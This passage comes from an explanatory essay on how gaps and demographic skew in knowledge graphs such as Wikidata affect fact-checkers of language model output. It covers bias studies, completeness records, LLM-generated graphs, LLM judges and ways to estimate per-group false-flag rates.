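El Khatib and Difallah also acknowledge that random deletion may not reflect uneven coverage or the long tail. Suppose an answer needs two triples about a person. Deleting 40% of all triples at random breaks 64% of such answers, spread evenly over everyone. If instead 40% of the people have no entry and the other entries are complete, only 40% of the answers break. The average score would fall less, but every answer about the people without entries would break. Test questions also tend to concern subjects that a strong model remembers, as shown by GPT-5.5 scoring 79% without a graph. Its memory would probably be a weaker substitute for the graph when the questions concern people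 about whom little has been published.

### Whose knowledge goes into the model

Some developers expect a curated graph to make a model less biased as well as more accurate. Kraft and Soulier tested this in *Knowledge-Enhanced Language Models Are Not Bias-Proof* (2024) by comparing the language model RoBERTa with KEPLER and CoLAKE, two modified versions that incorporate Wikidata.

They used three measures of stereotypes. SEAT measures how strongly a model associates groups with attributes, and a score of 0 means no association. CrowS-Pairs measures how often a model prefers a stereotypical sentence to a less stereotypical one, so 50% means no preference. StereoSet makes a similar comparison but also penalizes models for choosing meaningless words, and its ideal score is 100.

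| Measure | RoBERTa | KEPLER | CoLAKE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAT, average | 0.458 | 0.684 | 0.334 |
| SEAT, gender | 0.940 | 0.789 | 0.329 |
| SEAT, race | 0.307 | 0.374 | 0.340 |
| CrowS-Pairs, average | 58.7 | 58.2 | 58.5 |
| CrowS-Pairs, gender | 60.2 | 59.4 | 54.4 |
| CrowS-Pairs, race | 63.6 | 64.9 | 64.5 |
| StereoSet, overall | 67.1 | 65.5 | 66.5 |
| StereoSet, gender | 60.5 | 68.6 | 70.4 |
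| StereoSet, race | 68.9 | 64.0 | 65.1 |

Kraft and Soulier conclude that the enriched models kept their stereotypes on two of the three measures, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. On SEAT, CoLAKE improved and KEPLER got worse. The averages hide that both enriched models scored better than RoBERTa for gender and worse for race on all three measures. Several of the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

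The second test measured factual recall by having the models fill in blanks in sentences built from Wikidata triples, such as "Dante was born in ___", for ten relations including birthplace, occupation and employer. RoBERTa was right 19.4% of the time for men and 12.7% for women. The figures were 18.8% and 13.1% for KEPLER, and 21.0% and 13.8% for CoLAKE, so the gap remained about the same. Every answer in the test is in Wikidata, so facts missing from the graph cannot be the direct cause of the gap. The women's facts may have been harder to guess, for example because the women had less common occupations.

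Kraft and Soulier call the analysis preliminary and acknowledge that it covered only a few models, none of them recent. They also cite an earlier study by Melotte and colleagues, who trained language models on graphs of common-sense facts and found that bias increased with the size of the graph.

Kraft and Soulier mainly argue that the word "knowledge" hides whose knowledge it is. Engineers tend to treat knowledge as universal, as the anthropologist Diana Forsythe found when she studied AI developers in the early 1990s. Yet people choose what goes into Wikidata, and the people who edit Wikimedia's projects are mostly men with higher education, more than half of them in Western Europe. Papers on models enriched with knowledge graphs usually mention bias as a weakness of models trained on text, and rarely of the graph. Researchers who turned Wikidata's English triples into sentences for training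 described knowledge graphs as "factual in nature", but Kraft and Soulier found that women were only about 20% of the people in that training text. They argue that the label "knowledge" gives one group's selection of facts an authority it has not earned, and makes others less likely to examine it.

They connect this to epistemic injustice, the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for a wrong done to people in their capacity as knowers. Fricker describes two forms. In testimonial injustice, listeners find a speaker less credible because of prejudice about who the speaker is. In hermeneutical injustice, people lack the shared concepts to make sense of their own experience, because their group has had little part in creating those concepts. Fricker's example is sexual harassment, which was harder for women to understand and describe before the term existed.

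Kraft and Soulier argue that both forms occur in Wikimedia's projects, where editors dismiss some contributors because of who they are and the content then lacks those people's knowledge. The dismissal fits Fricker's definition well. The gaps fit best when the graph has no relation for something that matters to a group, since a missing birthplace is a missing fact rather than a missing concept. A program that deletes a true claim about a Kenyan politician has no prejudice of its own, but it can pass on the effects of an editor's prejudice.

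Kraft's dissertation, *On Knowledge in AI* (2025), extends the criticism to benchmarks. All but one of 30 popular benchmarks for question answering and reading were in English, and several favored male, Christian and Western subjects. A correction method could therefore delete many true claims about other subjects without lowering its score.

Defenders of these graphs can reasonably reply that a date of birth is true whoever entered it, so the argument applies to the choice of facts and not to the facts themselves. A graph is also far easier to inspect than a language model. Kraft and Soulier could count the women in Wikidata because its entries are open to everyone, but nobody can make that count from a language model's internal numbers. Anyone who finds a gap in Wikidata can also try to fill it. Calling the content "knowledge" can therefore mean that it is open to checking, without implying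 that it is neutral. The gender results also suggest that adding a graph can sometimes weaken a stereotype.

Kraft and Soulier could accept much of this, since they do not reject objectivity. They argue that a source becomes more objective when outsiders can criticize it, and they ask for clear documentation and more diverse contributors. This reply works best when a checker flags a claim and links to the triple behind the flag, and less well when the graph silently changes the answer, because the user then has no reason to look at the graph.

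## Which remedies work, and what do they cost?

An operator who knows that a graph covers some subjects poorly can change what the checker concludes when a fact is missing, give the checker more sources, or fill the gaps in the graph. Changing the conclusion takes the least work and prevents the most false flags, but it leaves poorly covered subjects largely unchecked. Adding sources lets the checker settle many of the remaining claims, but fewer of those about people who have had little written about them. Filling the gaps removes the cause, but volunteers work slowly and automatic methods add errors and biases.

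### Answering "unknown", or not answering

A separate "not enough information" verdict takes almost no effort to add, and it removes the false flags caused by missing facts. But it leaves far more claims unresolved for a thinly covered subject than for a well-covered one, as the earlier birthplace example showed.

Some systems go further and withhold any claim they cannot confirm. In the birthplace example, with 1,000 claims per subject, this would remove 90 true claims and 10 false ones about the well-covered subject, and 450 true claims and 50 false ones about the thinly covered one. Withholding claims is therefore worthwhile only if a false statement does more than nine times as much harm as the loss of a true one, which may be the case for drug doses but hardly for birthplaces. Even when it is worthwhile, readers interested in the thinly covered subject lose five times as many true statements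 as readers interested in the well-covered one.

*When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* (June 2026) measures this loss. The researchers deleted triples needed to answer questions from two collections, and a system built on a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, proposed replacements. The system accepted a proposal only if Wikipedia text supported it. Of the proposals it rejected, 24% were correct on one collection and 50% on the other.

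The filter's benefit is uncertain because the paper seems to apply a stricter test of correctness to the accepted triples than to the rejected ones. The accepted triples were right only 15% and 21% of the time, which would make the filter harmful if both tests were equally strict.

The rejections did not detectably lower the share of questions answered correctly, since most of the right answers did not depend on the disputed triples. This is weak evidence that fact-checking would be unaffected, because a system answering a question can often use other facts to reach the answer, but a checker judging a single claim needs that particular fact.

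### Recording where the graph is complete

A checker that marks a claim "unknown" where the graph is complete misses errors it could have caught. Razniewski and colleagues describe two kinds of record that mark such places. One, the completeness assertion, declares that the graph holds every triple matching a pattern, such as all the students Marie Curie advised. A checker can then mark the claim that she advised Louis de Broglie as contradicted, because he is not on the list.

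A cardinality assertion specifies how many values a property has. If the graph records that Curie had two children and names both, a claim that she had a third is an error. If it names only one, the checker should neither confirm nor reject a claim about another child. The count also makes coverage measurable, so an entry that lists two of Curie's 37 awards covers 5.4% of them.

Some databases already record how complete parts of their data are. The film database IMDb marks some cast lists as complete, and OpenStreetMap has pages where volunteers note how fully they have mapped each district of a city. Keeping these records takes work, because somebody has to vouch for each list and withdraw the record when it goes out of date. Volunteers will probably vouch first for the lists they care about, so the topics with gaps in their data may also lack these records.

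Software can guess which lists are complete from indirect signs, such as the person being popular or the list not having changed over recent versions of the graph. A program that combined several signs, trained on examples that crowd workers had checked, had an F1 score of at least 90% for nine of ten relations, all except spouses.

Both signs can work against neglected people. According to the survey, the popularity sign is usually right when it applies, but it misses many complete lists. A checker relying on it could refute false claims about famous people while leaving similar claims about obscure people unresolved. The other sign, that a list has stopped changing, is riskier because a list that nobody edits doesn't change either. The checker could mistake a neglected entry for a complete one and reject true claims about that person.

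A graph can also store negative facts, such as Wikidata's "no value" marks, one of which records that Angela Merkel has no children. The survey counted about 20,600 of these marks among more than a billion statements. It also counted 827,000 "different from" statements, which mark pairs of entries that people might confuse and could help a linker tell namesakes apart.

Researchers produce more negative facts by comparing an entry with its peers. Other leading physicists have a Nobel Prize, and Stephen Hawking's entry lists several awards but not that one, so the software infers that he never won it. Crowd workers judged 81% of these inferences correct, and 91% in a later version that also used the order of events, such as who won a prize before whom. *Improving Knowledge Graph Embeddings through Contrastive Learning with Negative Statements* (2025) notes that the Wikinegata platform publishes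 such statements for Wikidata.

These inferred facts could make coverage bias worse. If editors have entered only one of a physicist's awards, the software may infer that she never won the others. The graph would then contain false statements that she did not win them, and even a checker that follows the open-world rule would mark true claims about those awards as contradicted. Negative facts that a person entered with a reference do not carry this risk.

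### Can a language model tell when absence means "no"?

Where a language model gives the verdict, it has to apply these distinctions itself. *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 2,500 pairs of questions. Both questions in a pair show the model the same facts, which don't include the item asked about. In one, the source covers everything the question asks about, so the right answer is "no". In the other, it covers only part, so the right answer is "unknown". For example, suppose the question is whether any paper at a conference had a certain phrase in its title. The phrase's absence from the official index of all titles justifies a "no", but its absence from the top 20 search results or from a complete index of the main track alone does not.

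The table shows how often three models answered "no" when they should have answered "unknown", followed by how often they made the opposite mistake.

| Instructions to the model | Qwen3.5-9B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None about missing items | 37% / 22% | 41% / 12% | 76% / 1% |
| The rule explained | 27% / 13% | 13% / 20% | 45% / 5% |
| The rule, and "unknown" if in doubt | 13% / 31% | 12% / 22% | 31% / 7% |

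Explaining the rule reduced the wrong "no" answers for all three models. Telling them to choose "unknown" when in doubt helped Gemma with little downside, but Qwen gave fewer wrong "no" answers and more wrong "unknown" answers.

The models did worst when only the type of source implied that the list was partial, correctly answering "unknown" at most 28% of the time. When the text stated the coverage and the models reasoned step by step, all three answered both versions correctly for about 95% or more of the pairs. A checker that gives a model bare triples includes no information about coverage, so adding one sentence, such as "this list of her children may be incomplete", could prevent many false flags. The evidence comes from invented records and fairly small models, so the size of the benefit in a working checker is unknown.

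Li and Song propose that when nobody knows whether a list is complete, the checker can give a missing fact less weight where coverage is low. This reduces false flags but lets through more errors about poorly covered groups, and it requires a coverage figure for each group and relation.

### More graphs and more text

Combining graphs helps to the extent that their gaps differ. Two graphs that each hold half the facts about a subject hold 75% together if their gaps are independent, but only 50% if one is a copy of the other. The current YAGO and DBpedia are not independent of Wikidata, so adding either to it probably gains little. A national business register would add more facts about small Hungarian firms. Each added graph also requires another round of entity linking, which introduces its own mistakes.

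Text is a larger source, and earlier sections reported that falling back on a web search settled most of the claims that DBpedia left open. An alternative is to extract facts from text in advance and add them to the graph. *No Need to Be a Know-It-All* (Qudus, Pokharel and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach with checkers that judge a claim by the chains of triples connecting its two entities. These checkers fail when the connecting triples are missing. In the paper's example, an excerpt from Wikidata has entries for Otto Frank, Edith Frank and their daughters Anne and Margot, but no triples for the marriage or the children. A checker would find no support for the true claim that Otto and Edith were married, although Wikipedia states it.

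The software collects the English Wikipedia article on each entity in the claims, along with the articles that page links to. A language model condenses each article into a plain paragraph, and other programs replace the pronouns with names and extract triples. If this yields few triples, the language model searches the paragraph again and can create new relations, such as "married to". The software extracted about 160,000 triples for 3,238 entities and kept roughly 133,000 after removing duplicates and triples that broke Wikidata's rules.

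Two experts checked 200 of the remaining triples. They judged 86% of those with existing relations and 89% of those with new relations to be correct. If the samples are representative, the method added about 18,000 false triples.

Qudus and colleagues measured the benefit with AUROC, the chance that a checker scores a random true claim above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5. On one test set, a checker called COPAAL rose from 0.51 to 0.75, and the strongest system, FAVEL, rose from 0.72 to 0.79. On another test set, about places of birth and death, no checker gained more than about 0.05. Most of the benefit came from higher scores for true claims. Scores for false claims changed less.

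These tests favor the method because the researchers had matched the test claims to a 2022 version of DBpedia, which takes its facts from Wikipedia, and extracted text from Wikipedia of the same period. A person without an English article would gain nothing unless another article mentioned them. The extraction took about 85 hours on a server with one graphics processor, or about 95 seconds per entity. At that rate, the same machine would need about 30 years to process the ten million people in Wikidata.

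### Is the web skewed in the same direction?

The web has many of the same gaps as the graphs, but they are often smaller. When Kim's team switched the automatic checker from Wikipedia to Google, the gap between Bengali and Spanish nearly closed. But a search of the periodicals and the web turned up few dates of birth for the Victorian musicians missing from Wikidata.

Search settings also affect which claims a checker can confirm. FactCheck, the benchmark in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Knowledge Graph Validation* (Shami, Marchesin and Silvello, 2026), requests English pages from Google with the location set to the United States. This makes the results consistent, which suits a benchmark, but a checker with the same settings could miss a Bengali newspaper article that would confirm a claim about a Bengali politician.

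Failing to find support for a fact, even in a thorough text search, does not justify treating it as false. *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* searched 6,040 full Wikipedia articles for passages supporting the correct triples that its systems had restored. It found none for 76% to 96% of these triples, depending on the system and the test. In a narrower search in one of the tests, 96% of the correct triples and 96% of the incorrect ones lacked support, so the lack of a passage was almost no help in judging whether a triple was true.

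The researchers call these figures an upper limit because they required a single passage to state the fact and did not search infoboxes or the wider web. Many graph facts are also hard to find in prose because they are spread over several sentences or exist only as database entries.

### Volunteers and automatic completion

Volunteer campaigns, such as Wikipedia's Women in Red project, add articles about underrepresented groups. Nobody seems to have measured how much a campaign changed Wikidata's coverage or a checker's false flags. The overall share of women in Wikidata hardly changed between 2019 and 2025, but this is weak evidence of what campaigns achieved, since editors were also adding entries about men over the same period.

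Women's overall share of the people in Wikidata is also very hard to raise. Going from 22% to 30% would take about 1.1 million new entries for women and none for men, or nearly 50 from each of Wikidata's 24,000 active editors. A campaign can make a much larger proportional difference for a group with few entries. Five hundred new entries would increase the number of Kenyans in Wikidata by about 16%, but the number of Indians by less than 1%.

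The content of entries matters as much as their number. An entry with only a name and a short description helps the linker tell its subject from a namesake. But if volunteers add one of a scientist's five awards, a checker that assumes partial completeness will reject true claims about the other four, which it previously left undecided. Campaigns would do less harm by finishing one relation at a time, or by recording the total number of awards.

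Automatic completion predicts missing triples from patterns in the graph. For example, software may learn that married people usually live in the same place and fill in a missing residence from the spouse's entry. Most of this software predicts links between existing entries, so it cannot help people who have no entry, and missing entries are the main difference in coverage between countries.

Training can also build the closed-world rule into the software. *A hierarchy of faithfulness criteria for knowledge base completion* (2026) sorts candidate triples into those the graph proves, those it disproves and those it leaves undetermined. Developers usually create false examples by replacing part of a true triple at random, then train the software to give them all low scores, whether the graph disproves them or leaves them undetermined. With the invented Curie entry, which lists only Polish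 citizenship, "Marie Curie, citizen of, France" could become a false example.

Ripoll and colleagues note that inference can fill gaps as well as find them, and that Wikidata already marks some statements as inferred. They doubt that inference can reveal systematic gaps, partly because Wikidata contains too many violations of its own rules to work through. A checker can reduce the risk of relying on inferred statements by using them to support a claim but never to contradict one.

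### Facts taken from language models

Language models can supply new entries as well as new links. Researchers built the graph GPTKB v1.5 entirely from the answers of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They asked the model for facts about one subject, then about each new name in its answers, and so on, until they had over 100 million triples about 6.1 million entities. This cost more than $14,000. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues, 2026) reports that an average of only 43% of the sampled entities at each step were in Wikidata, so the method could in principle fill many missing entries.

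Ghosh and colleagues estimate that 75% of the triples are true. Another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, judged a sample using snippets from web searches, so it may have rejected some true facts that the web barely covers. Accuracy did not fall noticeably as the questions moved to more obscure subjects. Still, at 75% accuracy, copying the graph into Wikidata would add about one false fact for every three true ones.

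The model's graph, GPTKB, is also skewed. Americans account for 31.5% of its recorded nationalities but 4.3% of the world's population, while Indians account for 3.6% and 18.2%. Britons account for 12.4% of the recorded nationalities, and Chinese people for only about 1%. An earlier study found that 16% of the people in Wikidata were from North America as a whole. Filling Wikidata from GPTKB would therefore tilt it further toward the United States.

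The gender gap, however, is reversed in GPTKB, which records 116 women for every 100 men, compared with about 28 in Wikidata. The researchers attribute this to deliberate efforts to reduce bias in GPT-4.1. But only about 22% of the people have a recorded gender, and the model may mention gender more often for women. The ratio also varies widely by occupation, with about 40 women per man among nurses and 0.4 among software engineers. The researchers asked all their questions in English, which probably explains some of the national skew.

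### When models check the graph that checks them

Facts that models add to a graph have to be checked, and the obvious way is to use another model. FactCheck tests how well this works. Shami and colleagues gave five language models 13,530 triples from three collections and asked whether each was true, first from memory and then with evidence from the web. They calculated separate F1 scores for true and false triples.

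The models scored 0.70 to 0.76 at finding false triples from memory, and 0.80 to 0.90 with web evidence, on a collection where researchers had created the errors by altering true facts. On real triples from DBpedia, about 15% of which were false, they scored 0.20 to 0.37 from memory and 0.33 to 0.39 with evidence, compared with about 0.23 for a coin toss.

On the third collection, from YAGO, 99% of the triples were true, and no model scored above 0.03 at finding the false ones. In one count, Google's Gemma 2 made 207 mistakes on 1,386 triples. Only about 14 of the triples were false, so it must have rejected at least 190 or so true ones. For the same reason, a checker's flags become less reliable as the writer improves.

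Gathering evidence is also slow. Judging a triple took less than half a second from memory with the simplest instructions and about two to three seconds with evidence, but collecting the web pages took about six minutes per triple. Collecting them for the whole benchmark would take 57 days, one triple at a time.

The five models date from 2023 and 2024, and four are small. Current models would surely score higher, but they would still need an extremely low error rate on a graph in which 99% of the facts are true.

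A more basic problem arises when the same model fills a graph and is checked against it. Suppose GPT-4.1 has filled the gaps in a graph that an operator then uses to check GPT-4.1's answers. When the model repeats an error it added to the graph, the checker finds a matching triple and marks the claim as supported. True facts that the model never produced stay missing from the graph, so the checker flags them when another writer states them. The share of flagged claims falls, which looks like an improvement, but the checker now measures little more than whether the model's answers are consistent with its earlier output.

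Using a different model to check the new facts helps only if the two models make different mistakes, and the evidence on this is mixed. Shami and colleagues found that four models were mostly right about the same triples, and that a majority vote rarely beat the best single model. In *LLMs as Stratification Signals for KG Accuracy Evaluation*, Marchesin, Ceccarello and Silvello (2026) found only limited overlap between the errors of another set of four models.

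When FactCheck checks a triple from DBpedia, it discards Wikipedia pages from the evidence because the triple came from Wikipedia. An operator could take an equivalent precaution with model-written triples by recording which model wrote each one and never counting it as evidence for an answer from that model or a closely related one. A person, or a document that no model wrote, would then have to confirm the triple before the checker relies on it fully.

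### What an operator could publish

An operator could publish the checker's coverage and false-flag rate for each group, along with how it treats facts missing from the graph. The operator can't calculate either figure from the flag rate alone, because model errors and gaps in the graph both raise it. Checking a small sample by hand can separate the two causes.

The operator samples flagged and passed claims from each group, and people check whether each one is true without relying on the graph. The table uses the earlier example of a closed-world checker and a model that is right 90% of the time, with 100 flagged and 100 passed claims checked per group.

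| | Well-covered group | Thinly covered group |
|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged, of 1,000 | 190 | 550 |
| True claims among 100 flagged | 47 | 82 |
| True claims among 100 passed | 100 | 100 |
| Estimated true claims, of 1,000 | 899 | 901 |
| Estimated true claims wrongly flagged | 89 | 451 |
| False-flag rate | 10% | 50% |

The operator calculates the false-flag rate by scaling each sample up to its full set and dividing the wrongly flagged true claims by all true claims. Allowing for chance in the flagged samples, the rate would be about 8% to 12% for the first group and 48% to 52% for the second. The samples also show that the model is equally accurate about both groups.

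Comparing missed errors between groups takes larger samples because these errors are rarer. If 1% of the passed claims about one group are false and 5% about the other, the operator needs to check about 280 passed claims per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. As in the test proposed earlier, the sample should cover many people.

Marchesin and colleagues base their cost estimates on 45 seconds to identify an entity, 25 seconds to check a fact about it, and $5.71 per fact for each expert. With three experts per claim, the 400 checks in the table would take each expert about eight hours and cost about $6,900 in total. Facts about obscure people would take longer to check. Shami and colleagues put the time for a single fact at up to several minutes.

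Replacing the experts with a language model would save money but make the estimate less accurate. Marchesin and colleagues asked four models to judge the DBpedia triples, of which 85% are true, and DeepSeek-V3's judgments gave an estimate of 47%. The models were more useful for sorting the facts into groups by how likely they were to be true. People then check a few facts from each group, and the final estimate depends only on their judgments.

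This sorting cut the number of facts to check from 224 to 195 for DBpedia and from 116 to 54 for a collection of sports facts, with a five-point margin of error. These figures are for estimating a graph's accuracy, but the same sorting could reduce the work of estimating a checker's false flags.

The checkers should also note whether each false flag came from a missing entry, a match to the wrong entry, a missing fact or a missing relation, because better linking software can fix a wrong match, but a missing entry requires new data. The checkers have to record each person's gender, nationality and period themselves, since the graph has no such details for the people it leaves out. They should publish the rates with the graph's version and date, because each update can change the results.
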